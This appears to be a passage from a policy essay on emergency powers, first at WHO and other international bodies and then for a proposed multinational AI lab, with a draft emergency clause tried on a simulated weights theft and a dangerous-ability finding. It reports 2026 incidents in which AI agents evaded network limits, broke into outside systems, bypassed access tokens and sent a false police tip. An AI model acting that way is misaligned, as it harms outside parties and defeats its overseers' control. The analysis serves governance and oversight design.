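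WHO's website had associated a pandemic with "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". In early May, between the two declarations, WHO removed this description without public discussion, leaving wide geographical spread as the only requirement for a pandemic. H1N1 turned out to be mild for most people, so the change looked suspicious. The Fineberg committee cleared WHO of malfeasance and accepted that the new wording matched the intended meaning, but criticized WHO for failing to dispel the suspicion.

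Twenty-two European governments had signed contracts to buy vaccines if there was a pandemic, and the declaration of phase 6 in June 2009 automatically activated eleven of these contracts. Those governments bought large amounts of vaccine that they never used. In early 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national legislators with no authority over WHO, opened its own inquiry. In a resolution that June, it found grave shortcomings in WHO's decision-making and called for more openness.

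WHO now names its emergency advisers and publishes their conflicts of interest at the outset, and in 2013 it issued a new influenza guideline. Kreuder-Sonnen counts these changes as a rollback, but they mostly affect how openly the Director-General acts rather than what she may do. The members left the power to declare an emergency in place, and Directors-General have used it eight more times.

### The emergency trap

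Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen use H1N1 to illustrate the "emergency trap", in which each emergency makes another more likely. An organization with emergency powers can more easily treat the next problem as an emergency, and others expect it to act. Its officials also have an incentive to expand their authority.

WHO's later record gives this argument limited support. Directors-General have declared nine emergencies in the nineteen years since the regulations took effect, and critics have usually complained that they waited too long. WHO's committee on MERS, another respiratory disease, had met nine times by June 2015 without finding an emergency. In 2014, the turning point for WHO was an air passenger who carried Ebola from Liberia to Lagos, although the virus had already spread across three countries and the regulations require only a risk of international spread.

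There is better evidence that precedents can weaken the procedure. Director-General Tedros waited for his experts in 2020, overruled most of them in 2022 and acted before they met in 2026. He had good reasons each time, but his successor could rely on these precedents with weaker arguments.

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen propose separating the decision that an emergency exists from the decision about what to do. For example, a committee of member states could declare the emergency, and only then could the executive head choose measures. This would have been easy in May 2026, when the Assembly was about to open, but harder in most other crises. When an executive head has to act within hours, it might work better to let her declare the emergency but require another body's approval for the more burdensome measures.

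### Procedure and its limits

Some legal scholars share Carl Schmitt's doubt that law can restrain emergency power, because officials can stretch the broad terms of emergency rules to cover almost anything. Heath answers that this problem affects vague standards much more than procedural rules. People can argue endlessly about whether an outbreak is "extraordinary", but it is usually clear whether the Director-General consulted the committee and published its advice.

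Heath proposes three principles for WHO:

- **Managed decentralization:** national governments lead, with help from expert networks. A committee meets early and asks whether the outbreak has overwhelmed them.
- **Epistemic openness:** the advisers include people who understand economics, human rights and the affected communities, because the decisions affect much more than health.
- **Forced dissent:** the procedure brings out disagreement among advisers who would otherwise feel pressure to be unanimous.

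When Heath wrote, the committee and the Director-General had always agreed in public. The split votes of 2020 and 2022 suggest that advisers can disagree without much pressure to do so.

Procedural rules are also weak when the official they bind is the only one who enforces them. The final time limit on temporary recommendations is quite precise, but the recommendations on polio have long outlasted it, because no one but the Director-General enforces it.

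Jonathan White, a political theorist at the London School of Economics, worries more about power that no emergency rule covers. In the forum by Heupel and colleagues, Markus Patberg draws on White's account of the euro crisis, in which governments and officials created new bodies outside the usual procedures. One was the "troika" of the European Commission, the ECB and the International Monetary Fund, which set the terms of loans to countries such as Greece. No single person declared an emergency and then ended it, and nearly all of these arrangements lasted. Patberg doubts that an emergency clause could have contained them, since such a clause is better suited to limiting a defined measure like a curfew than to controlling how institutions are founded.

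The H1N1 episode fits White's concern. The formal emergency declaration of April 2009 caused much less trouble than the June declaration of phase 6, which rested on a planning document and an edited web page. A sunset clause in the regulations would not have applied to phase 6. In their joint reply, Kreuder-Sonnen and White still consider well-designed emergency rules worth debating. That seems right, provided the rules also cover informal acts like the June declaration.

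Informal power is also easier to lose. The IAEA's Director General has arranged nine ceasefires at Zaporizhzhia without a specific legal power to do so, but either Russia or Ukraine can refuse another. The troika's power was much more durable because the debtor countries needed the money.

### How much six cases can show

All six cases begin with an organization that took a new power. In *Christian Kreuder-Sonnen. 2019. Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, a review of the book, Vabulas (2020) asks about the crises in which organizations did too little. Kreuder-Sonnen concedes in his article that his choice of cases cannot show when authority leaps occur. Omitting crises without a leap does less damage to his account of what happens after one, but six cases are few for a theory with several conditions. Only the two WHO cases clearly depend on a decision by an executive head.

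How to classify the outcomes is also debatable. SARS led to a permanent power with new limits, and H1N1 led to new limits on a power that was already permanent. One could call both partial ratchets. Monika Heupel makes a similar point about the Security Council, whose members have legislated on only three subjects. In her view, states accept such legislation in limited circumstances but not as a general practice. If a mixed result can count as either a ratchet or a rollback, the theory is hard to disprove. Vabulas adds that a ratchet may simply be a reform in which members rightly replaced inadequate rules. That is a plausible description of the changes made in 2005.

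The interests of powerful states explain the two WHO cases about as well as persuasion does. The SARS warnings hurt China and Canada, while the other powerful states gained protection and lost little. The H1N1 declaration cost wealthy European governments money, and European legislators led the criticism. Kreuder-Sonnen's best counterexample is the sanctions lists, where the Council gave way although its most powerful members wanted to keep the power. But Britain and France, both permanent members of the Council, had a practical reason to repair the system apart from the opponents' arguments, because they were then in the EU and its court's ruling bound them.

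Gradual growth explains part of the SARS case too. Before 2003, WHO was using unofficial outbreak reports and drafting wider rules. The crisis explains the timing of the members' agreement, but much of what they agreed to predated it.

Heupel also describes ways to make a power normal without persuading its opponents. To carry out the 2004 resolution, a Council committee worked with established agencies, asked for the kind of reports that states already wrote for other bodies, and did not punish governments that ignored their duties. This left opponents with less and less to object to. Such routines may preserve more powers than speeches do, and they are harder for outsiders to notice.

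### More authority on paper, less money

The "pandemic emergency" level that WHO's members added to the regulations in 2024 looks like another ratchet, though a modest one. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO, citing its handling of COVID-19 among other reasons. The United States rejected the amendments that July, and its withdrawal took effect in January 2026. In May 2025 the Assembly approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, 21% less than the $5.3 billion first proposed.

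Formal powers and real capacity can therefore move in opposite directions, as had already happened at WHO. Its members had greatly extended the Director-General's legal authority in 2005, but Heath reports that cuts after the 2008 financial crisis left the emergency units understaffed when Ebola broke out in 2014. According to Vabulas, even Kreuder-Sonnen's book ends by acknowledging that the problem is "a growing lack" of authority in international organizations rather than an excess.

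His theory largely leaves out this kind of loss. A government that fails to persuade the others to limit a power can stop paying or leave. The American withdrawal left the regulations unchanged but took away a major source of money and expertise. It probably also made WHO more dependent on its remaining large donors, so a Director-General with more formal authority may be less free to act. The members partly offset this in May 2025 by raising compulsory dues by 20%, since donors cannot attach conditions to dues.

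A shortage of money might strengthen the emergency trap. Declaring an emergency costs almost nothing, and it attracts attention and donations that a poor organization cannot get otherwise. WHO's contingency fund was nearly empty when Tedros declared the Ebola emergency in May 2026. The outbreak gave him ample reason, and nothing suggests money influenced him, but a future head with a weaker case could be tempted to declare an emergency to attract funds.

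### Safeguards that the cases support

1. The emergency rules cover every act with a similar effect, including alert levels and planning documents. The H1N1 case is the main reason for this.
2. If officials change a definition or threshold during a crisis, they publish the old text, the new text and their reasons the same day.
3. The executive head can declare an emergency alone, but a body she did not appoint must approve measures that impose heavy costs on particular members.
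4. The names and interests of her advisers are public from the start.
5. Only the governing body can extend a measure beyond its final time limit. Otherwise the limit may go the way of the one on polio recommendations.
6. An emergency act does not create authority for the next one. If the head used a power that no rule gave her, the members vote within a year on whether to adopt it, and without a vote nobody may use it again. Brundtland's power would probably have survived such a vote.
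7. People whom a measure singles out can ask an independent panel to review it. The Security Council began to protect people on its lists only after years of pressure, including from a court.
8. Governments do not tie purchases or new laws automatically to the declaration. Eleven European governments lost the chance to ask in June 2009 whether they still wanted the vaccine.
9. When members give the head a new duty in emergencies, they also decide how to pay for it from compulsory dues.

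## Which acts the director of a joint AI lab could take alone

Oil stocks, hospitals and reactors mostly belong to individual countries, so a government that dislikes an executive head's decision can often decline to follow it. In a joint AI lab, several states would own a single model. Anyone with enough access could copy or delete it within hours, and nobody could recover a copy once it was taken. The founders would therefore have to specify quite precisely what the director may do without waiting for the members to meet.

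### A laboratory with several owners

The member states would pay for the lab's computers, appoint its director and decide together how to use the models it trained. People often compare the idea to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954. In 2023 Lewis Ho and colleagues considered a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would develop advanced AI and share access to it. Later that year Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter version, the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

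Other plans do not propose a shared lab. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), but this organization would help governments cooperate rather than train models for them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) plans for emergencies in detail, but for a lab owned solely by the US government.

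A joint lab could face at least four kinds of emergency. One is an apparent theft of the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and are leaving the building at 100 megabytes a second, the thief will have a full copy in about five and a half hours, so a board that meets the next day would be too late to stop it.

The lab might also find a dangerous ability while training or testing a model. On 1 September 2026 the American company OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. At first, only trusted testers would get the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

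A model can act outside its permissions. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that no human directed the individual steps.

Finally, a model may help discover something that endangers people outside the lab. The American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026).

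### Protective and reversible

One proposal would let the director act alone only in ways that, like closing the canal lock, are protective (they reduce a danger and give nobody a new advantage) and can be reversed without unacceptable losses.

The words about advantage matter most, because a director can describe almost any act as reducing some danger. She could argue that giving the model to one friendly army would deter an attack, and she might be right, but that army would gain an ability the other members lack. She has to judge whether an act is reversible by how hard it would be to undo on the day the board can meet. A training run can restart from its last saved copy, so pausing it for two days delays it by little more than two days.

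| Act | Protective? | Reversible? | Director alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a training run | Yes | Yes, if short | Yes |
| Cut the lab's outside connections | Yes | Yes, if short | Yes |
| Isolate the weights on offline machines | Yes, if they stay at the same site | Yes | Yes |
| Withdraw a release | Yes | Yes, if short | Yes |
| Warn all members | Yes | No | Yes, as a duty |
| Warn outsiders in danger | Yes | No | Yes, with few details |
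| Warn one member first | No | No | No |
| Delete the weights | Yes | No | No |
| Publish a flaw | Partly, because it also helps attackers | No | No |
| Use the model to defend others | Partly, because it also reveals weak points | Often not | No |
| Hand the model to one government | No | No | No |
| Start a larger run | No | Partly | No |

Some of these answers depend on details. Isolating the weights is no longer protective if the director moves them to a vault in another member's territory, because that government could seize them. Withdrawing a release works only if users reach the model through the lab's computers, because anyone who has downloaded the weights will keep their copy.

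The members can stop a larger training run once it has begun, but they cannot recover the money already spent or undo what the staff have learned. A director may argue that a larger run is defensive because a rival is about to overtake the lab. That argument could justify nearly anything, which is a good reason to have the board decide on larger runs.

### Warnings need an exception

The director should be required to warn the lab's members immediately, much as the IAEA's Director General must alert its Board. It would be absurd to block these warnings by asking whether the act can be undone. Strictly applied, that test would forbid her to warn anyone, because she cannot take back a warning.

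It is harder to say whether the director could warn outsiders alone. If the lab's model has broken into a hospital's network, the hospital needs to know that night, before the board has met. But a public warning has effects that the director does not control. On 2 December 2026 the US government issued two notices about the cryptographic weaknesses. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat in one notice, while the National Security Agency, the only signatory of the other, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

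The director should therefore send the people in danger a single message, limited to what they need to protect themselves. The director can withhold the method and the cause until the board has met. The people in danger may live in a rival state, and governments have begun to prepare for that. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

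Publishing a flaw is more dangerous than warning about it, because the details needed to fix a flaw can often be used to exploit it. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described two improved attacks, one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic said neither attack affected any system in use. In December the weaknesses were in cryptography that people rely on, and the two companies withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings.

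That distinction is sensible, but applying it requires knowing whether any important system depends on the flawed method. If the director gets this wrong, the damage is permanent. Once the people most at risk have been warned privately, waiting a day or two to publish usually does little harm, so the board can make the decision.

### Telling one government first

Anthropic and OpenAI say they promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. This was a reasonable choice for two American companies, because their government could check the findings and issue advice, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

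In a joint lab, the same choice would fail the protective test. A government that learns first can repair its own systems while the others remain exposed, and its spies may be able to read the others' messages. If the lab kept the discovery dates secret, as the two companies did, the members could not easily find out how long this head start had lasted. Nothing suggests that the US government used the findings this way, but the other members of a joint lab could not rule it out.

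Telling all seven governments instead of one increases the risk of a leak. If each independently has a 2% chance of leaking, the risk rises from 2% to about 13% (1 − 0.98⁷). The director can reduce the harm from a leak by telling one named official in each state, at the same hour, which kind of encryption to stop using, but not how to break it. A leak of that message would cause alarm, but it would give an attacker only a hint about the weakness.

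The same problem arises when a lab lets only trusted testers use a dangerous ability, as OpenAI did with Astra. The restriction is protective and the lab can relax it later, but those testers get the ability before anyone else. A director could impose such a restriction without asking the board if the board had already approved the list of testers or if nobody outside the lab was on it.

### Deleting the weights

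Deletion fails the test, even though it can look like the safest response to a dangerous model. It would also help little in most of the emergencies described above. After a theft, deleting the lab's copy would leave the thief's copy intact and deprive the members of the best means of studying what the thief can do with it. When a model has acted outside its permissions, switching it off and moving the weights offline stops it just as well as deletion and preserves the evidence for an inquiry.

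A cryptographic method called secret sharing can provide most of the protection of deletion while still allowing the model to be recovered. The lab encrypts the weights and splits the key into seven parts, one for each member state, so that any four parts are enough to reconstruct the key. In an emergency the director destroys every readable copy of the weights and every complete copy of the key. Nobody at the lab can then use the model, and neither can anyone who steals the disks. Four members can agree to restore the model, and if four refuse, it is lost by the decision of a majority.

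The remaining case for real deletion is an armed seizure. Soldiers, possibly sent by the host country's own government, might take over the building and force the staff to hand over the weights. If the lab has not set up a split key, the director may have an hour to decide. But the members can foresee this danger, so they can approve deletion in advance for a seizure alone, as the IEA's members approved their oil plan before the war of January 1991. The director would then have to judge only whether a seizure had occurred.

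### How long a pause stays reversible

Pausing the model can hurt the people who depend on it, even though nothing is destroyed. Suppose hospitals in two member states receive 10,000 scans a day and use the lab's model to help read them. Without it, their doctors can read only 6,000, so the backlog grows by 4,000 a day. Once the service returns, the hospitals can read 2,000 more scans a day than arrive.

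After a three-day pause, the backlog is 12,000 scans and takes six days to clear, for a total delay of 54,000 patient-days (half of 9 × 12,000). After a thirty-day pause, the backlog is 120,000 scans and takes sixty days to clear, for a total delay of 5.4 million patient-days. A pause ten times as long thus causes a hundred times as much waiting, and some patients will get their diagnosis too late for it to be useful. This is a strong reason to limit the director to a few days, and to let her keep essential services running on an older model that is not under suspicion.

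Long pauses also weaken a lab's position among its rivals. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei's explanation that he wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a joint lab were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up almost half its lead, and a later vote could not restore it.

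No incident prompted the delay. The director of a joint lab with the same concerns would have had time to ask the board, so an emergency power would not cover the decision, even though it was protective.

Anthropic's other large restriction of the autumn is closer to what an emergency power is for. The company cut live internet access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude, the company's AI model, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around fee or access-token requirements to reach data, and used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, notified each agency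 and briefed the White House.

This restriction passes both tests easily, because it affected only the company's own work and the company can restore access at any time. Access is to stay off until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). That condition suits a company that answers to itself, but in a joint lab it would let the director decide when her own measure ended. The same arrangement has let WHO's polio recommendations run for so long.

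### Stopping quickly, noticing late

The companies could already stop their own systems without asking anyone, and they sometimes did so very quickly once they understood that something was wrong. Anthropic began reviewing records of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. It found signs that Claude had reached the internet, and it stopped all such tests the same day.

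But the earliest incident dated from January, about six months before the stop. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's models had gained access to outside organizations' real systems in four cases, because a test environment that should have been closed was connected to the internet by mistake. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI later said that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

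The false police tip followed the same pattern. An Anthropic model submitted it to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July, and it went to a spam folder (Wilson, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*, 2026). Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). The company reportedly discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). If so, it spent at most 19 of the 81 days deciding what to tell the police, because it didn't know about the tip before then.

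Wider legal powers would not have shortened any of these delays. A joint lab would gain more from staff who read the logs every day and have the right to stop a run themselves. It would also need to repair the fault before restarting. When OpenAI rebuilt a service its agents had been using and wiped the message board they had made there, the agents built a new board within days of the tests resuming.

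A quick disclosure can leave something out. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, a week after it began looking, based on an automated search of about 141,000 records. The search had missed a set of records containing a fourth incident. The company later scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Disclosing the three cases early still seems right, because the organizations concerned could start checking their systems. A director who warns people within hours will often be in the same position and should make clear that the warning is incomplete.

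### Larger majorities for acts that are hard to undo

Once the board meets, it needs a voting rule for acts that the director could not take alone. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests simple majorities for lower-risk decisions that the board can reverse, such as approving a new way of testing models. More consequential and potentially irreversible decisions would need a supermajority. Examples are letting staff use a newly trained model inside the project and resuming training after a pause.

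The plan also lets any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately. A designated colleague carries out the halt and stays away from the model while on duty so that the model cannot manipulate them. The staff member might then have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and a report of any credible threat would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that someone could use this right for sabotage, and relies on the safeguard that any longer pause needs senior approval. The US president could also order a halt.

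This arrangement makes stopping easy and resuming harder than it looks, which is desirable if the danger is real. On the earlier board of seven, where each state votes in favour with probability 0.7, a motion to resume that needs five votes fails about 35% of the time, and the run stays stopped even though four members may want it to continue. In a project owned by one government, that would be a disagreement among experts, but in a joint lab, three states that are behind in AI could keep the others' most valuable asset switched off, possibly to win concessions on something else.

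It is also not always clear which decisions are irreversible. The board can stop a resumed training run the next day, but something irreversible may happen before then. The case for requiring a larger majority to resume therefore depends on how bad the consequences could be. A joint lab might do better to let a simple majority end a short emergency pause, and require a supermajority only for connecting a model to outside systems or releasing its weights.

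### Wider powers or narrower ones

The protective-and-reversible test assumes that the director can keep the situation stable until the members meet. Sometimes she can't, and doing nothing then has irreversible effects too. In the theft example, the hours lost to waiting matter more than any pause that follows. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over decisions that can't be undone is meaningful only if someone can prevent or limit them before their effects become irreversible. They also want people with the power to stop a system to be held accountable for failing to use that power.

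The test allows the director to cut the connection during a theft, because doing so is protective and reversible, and a director who failed to do it should have to explain why. Supporters of wider powers can point to what happens after a theft. Suppose the thief is using the model to attack power stations, and the lab's own copy could find and repair the weaknesses first. In August 2026 the signatories of a letter on AI and cyber defence predicted a growing number of complicated attacks and said that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. To use the model this way, the director would have to scan other people's systems, and would end up with a list of where each country is most vulnerable. On a strict reading of the test, she must wait for the board while the attacks continue.

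The IAEA's ceasefires at Zaporizhzhia are also an argument for flexible powers, since no closed list of permitted acts would have included them. But each ceasefire needed the agreement of both armies, which protected the states most affected. A lab director could deploy a model on foreign networks without anyone else's agreement.

One reason to give the director narrower powers is doubt about the person in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to giving Amodei so much power over the pace of AI, noting that his company is currently winning the race he wants to slow. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Even if the promise is sincere, Anthropic alone would decide whether that condition had been met.

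The director of a joint lab would own no shares in it, but she could still use protective acts to serve her country, her career or her chances of reappointment. She could pause a run just before it produced something one government wanted, or cut connections in a way that left a favoured member with access. The founders can prevent some of this by requiring her to treat all members alike. They can also shorten the time she acts alone, which is easier for a lab with seven members than for WHO with its almost two hundred.

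If the board can vote remotely within a day, the narrow list looks like the better choice. It lets the director stop, disconnect, isolate and warn, which is usually enough until the board votes, and the members can approve plans in advance for armed seizure and for defending their own power stations with the model. The list does not cover an unplanned emergency in which waiting a day would do permanent harm that only a permanent act could prevent. The director would then have to exceed her powers openly and ask the members to ratify the act the next day. She should know that they can refuse and dismiss her for it, so her contract has to allow that dismissal, which the OPCW's arrangements with Bustani did not.

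## A draft emergency clause for a joint AI lab, tried on three incidents

The closest existing model for such a lab's emergency clause is in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which is meant to stop frontier AI rather than share it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published it in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Under the draft, states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, would enforce the limits. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would oversee it.

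If "inaction poses a security risk," Article III lets the Director-General immediately change the training limits, the number of chips an owner may keep unmonitored, and the boundaries of forbidden research. A change lasts thirty days and then needs the council's approval to continue, which either state can veto.

### Thirty days in either direction

The emergency power covers "time-sensitive changes" but does not require them to make the rules stricter. The security condition suggests tightening, but a Director-General could argue that a rogue state is building a dangerous model and that the coalition needs a larger one to defend itself. Inaction would then be the security risk, and loosening the limit would be the remedy. Scher and colleagues explain in their notes on amending the treaty that it resists pressure to relax the limits because doing so takes consensus on the council. Article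 III has no such protection for the first thirty days.

A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their rated speed, reaches the permitted 10²⁴ operations in about 56 hours. If the limit were loosened for thirty days, the data centre could train a model with almost thirteen times that amount, and the model would still exist after the old limit returned. Tightening the limit does much less lasting harm, because a developer can resume a halted run. The emergency power should therefore allow only stricter limits.

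Article III also leaves unclear whether the United States or China could cancel a change during the thirty days. Another paragraph of the article gives each of them a veto over the technical body's decisions, which suggests that they could, but the emergency paragraph mentions their approval only after day thirty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the changes as lasting "up to thirty days", which fits an early veto slightly better. Nothing in the article stops the Director-General from issuing the same change again on day thirty-one.

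### A pause with no end date

Article IV lets the technical body pause a training run that shows worrying abilities or behaviour "until it deems it safe" to continue. The commentary does not explain why this power has no time limit when the other lasts thirty days, but the treaty's purpose suggests a reason. If the pause expired automatically, a run that had alarmed the inspectors could resume just because the council was deadlocked. A mistaken pause does fairly little harm by comparison, because the treaty permits only runs that were already modest by 2025 standards.

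The pause is weaker if the general veto applies to it. The United States could then veto the technical body's pause of a run in an American data centre. China could still refuse to approve the next American run, because inspectors from both countries must agree before any monitored run starts.

The technical body is a regulator with no users and no money invested in the run, so it loses nothing by waiting. The director of a joint lab would be stopping her own members' project, and the members would pay for every idle day. A time limit therefore suits her better than it suits a regulator.

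The draft has shorter deadlines elsewhere. A state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's order, acknowledge another state's complaint within 36 hours, and answer it within five days. But the council can order an inspection only by consensus and has no deadline for doing so. A lab's emergency clause needs deadlines for the members as well.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. It assumes a lab with seven member states, each with one vote on the board. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

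| Element | Rule | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The director has evidence of a danger that could do serious harm within 24 hours | The board can meet in 24 hours, so it can deal with anything slower |
| Permitted acts | Four: stop a run or service, cut connections, isolate the weights, warn people in danger | All four protect without favouring a member, and all but warnings are easy to undo at first |
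| Notice | All seven members hear at the same time, within 2 hours of the act | Staff need most of that time to check the basic facts |
| Written reasons | Two pages within 12 hours: what she knew, what she did, what would make her stop | Delegates get half a day to consult their capitals before the latest meeting time |
| Spending ceiling | $10 million in new commitments for each emergency | 100 outside specialists at $5,000 a day cost $3.5 million for a week, which leaves $6.5 million for equipment |
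| First meeting | Within 24 hours, by secure video link, with no quorum | 24 hours include daytime in every capital |
| Lapse date | The act ends after 72 hours unless four members approve it, and she cannot reissue it without a vote | Three days from a Friday night include a working day, except on a long weekend |
| Renewal | Four votes for the first 14 days, five for the next 30, six for each 30 after that | By day 47 the members have had time to write an ordinary rule |
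| Deputy | A deputy of another nationality takes over if the director does not answer within 15 minutes | A thief copying 100 megabytes a second gets 4.5% of a 2-terabyte model in that time |
| Good faith | Nobody loses a job or pays damages for an act she reasonably believed the clause allowed; three outsiders settle disputes | Three people cannot tie |
| Removal | Five votes, after a hearing within 14 days; four votes suspend her emergency powers at once | If four could dismiss her, the majority that rejected an act could also punish her for it |
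| Records | An independent officer secures the logs and messages within 1 hour and keeps them for 10 years | Computers soon overwrite logs, and an inquiry can start years later |
| Inquiry | An investigator chosen in advance starts within 7 days and reports the basic facts by day 16 | The members hold their first renewal vote by day 17 |

A two-hour deadline for notice is demanding but realistic. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence warnings. Within a year, it had cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still runs drills that aim to deliver a test message in under ten minutes, and a joint lab could run similar drills twice a year. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) would give AI companies much longer, four business days, to report a material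 change in how far they have automated their own research, so an alarm on a Friday night might not be reported until the following Thursday.

The protection for good faith uses a standard that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends for whistleblowers, a "reasonable belief" that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The protection should also cover the engineer who raises the alarm. It shields individuals, but the lab itself should still compensate outsiders harmed by a mistaken shutdown, such as a hospital that loses its service. Model legislation from the Center for AI Policy, an American group, similarly provides for compensating innocent parties when the government intervenes in an AI emergency.

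Israel's yearly renewals suggest that a clause needs a rising majority even if it already has a lapse date and an inquiry. According to *Permanent Emergency*, the renewals became routine even though the Supreme Court had limited what the government could do under emergency regulations.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI labs to publish a register of their decisions. In an emergency, an unpublished record is more important, because a public register would have to leave out the details a thief could use.

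### Friday night: a suspected theft

Suppose a thief starts copying the 2-terabyte model out of the building at 100 megabytes a second, as in the earlier theft example. The director is on a flight and cannot answer her phone.

| Time | What happens | Share copied |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 21:00 | Copying begins | 0% |
| 21:40 | An engineer notices the traffic and calls the director | 12% |
| 21:55 | The deputy takes over and cuts the lab's outside connections | 16.5% |
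| 22:55 | The records officer has secured the logs | 16.5% |
| 23:55 | Latest time for notice to all seven members | 16.5% |
| Saturday 09:55 | Latest time for written reasons | 16.5% |
| Saturday 21:55 | Latest time for the board to meet | 16.5% |
| Monday 21:55 | The lab reconnects unless four members have approved the cut | |

If nobody had cut the connections, the thief would have had the whole model by 02:33 on Saturday. If the deputy had been required to wait two hours for the director instead of fifteen minutes, the thief would have got 48% of it. If the engineer could have cut the connections without asking anyone, the thief would have got only 12%. The clause should therefore require no wait for cutting connections, although this would occasionally mean a needless hour offline.

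The rule on equal notice causes a different problem. Suppose the engineers trace the traffic on Saturday morning to a server run by a contractor of one member's intelligence service. That member received the notice at the same time as everyone else, so its agents have had all night to wipe the server. The deputy could hardly have left one member out, because she did not yet know which one to suspect. The weights are safe because the copying stopped before the notice went out, but some of the evidence may be gone. The first notice should therefore describe what the lab has shut down but not how it detected the theft.

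The suspected state can still vote on Saturday. With seven members, this does little harm, because any four of the other six can keep the connections closed.

### Day 50: a dangerous ability in an unfinished model

The second incident happens during a 100-day training run on 100,000 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, the run costs $4.8 million a day and $480 million in all. The lab tests the model each time the total computation doubles, the most cautious interval that Hastings-Woodhouse found in the companies' policies. If the run keeps a steady pace, the last three tests fall on days 25, 50 and 100.

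At 10:00 on day 50, a Tuesday, the results show that the half-trained model can plan an attack on a city's water pumps. The head of safety wants to stop training, because more of it could also make the model better at escaping. The head of research replies that the model has no outside connections and that nobody can misuse it before its release. On a strict reading of the trigger, the head of research is right, because serious harm within 24 hours is unlikely.

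The director stops the run at 11:00 anyway. She notifies the members by 13:00 and sends her reasons by 23:00. When the board meets on Wednesday at 11:00, three states support the pause, three oppose it and one abstains because it wants more tests. No state changes its position by Friday at 11:00, when the pause lapses and the run restarts, although no majority has found it safe. By then the members have paid $14.4 million for idle chips.

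The clause fails here in two ways. The first is that its trigger covers sudden harm but not a danger that grows with training. The members could fix this before the run by agreeing on abilities that count as a trigger however slowly the harm might come. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests setting the level at which staff must report an ability well below the level at which they must stop. With that rule, the board might have heard about the pumps before day 50. The tests would also have to be more frequent, because the doubling rule schedules none between day 50 and the end of the run.

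The other failure is the automatic lapse. Suppose a needless pause of 14 days costs $67 million and wrongly resuming the run would cause $2 billion of damage. When the members cannot decide, restarting is the better default only if the pause is more than about 97% likely to be a mistake. That favours the open-ended pause in the MIRI draft. But if restarting the run required four votes, the same split would leave the chips idle at $144 million a month, and the three states that support the pause could demand concessions for their votes. A reasonable compromise is to let a pause based on a failed safety test continue for 14 days without a vote, then lapse unless four members renew it. That would give the lab two weeks to run the tests the undecided member wants.

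### Monday morning: one member wants the model for itself

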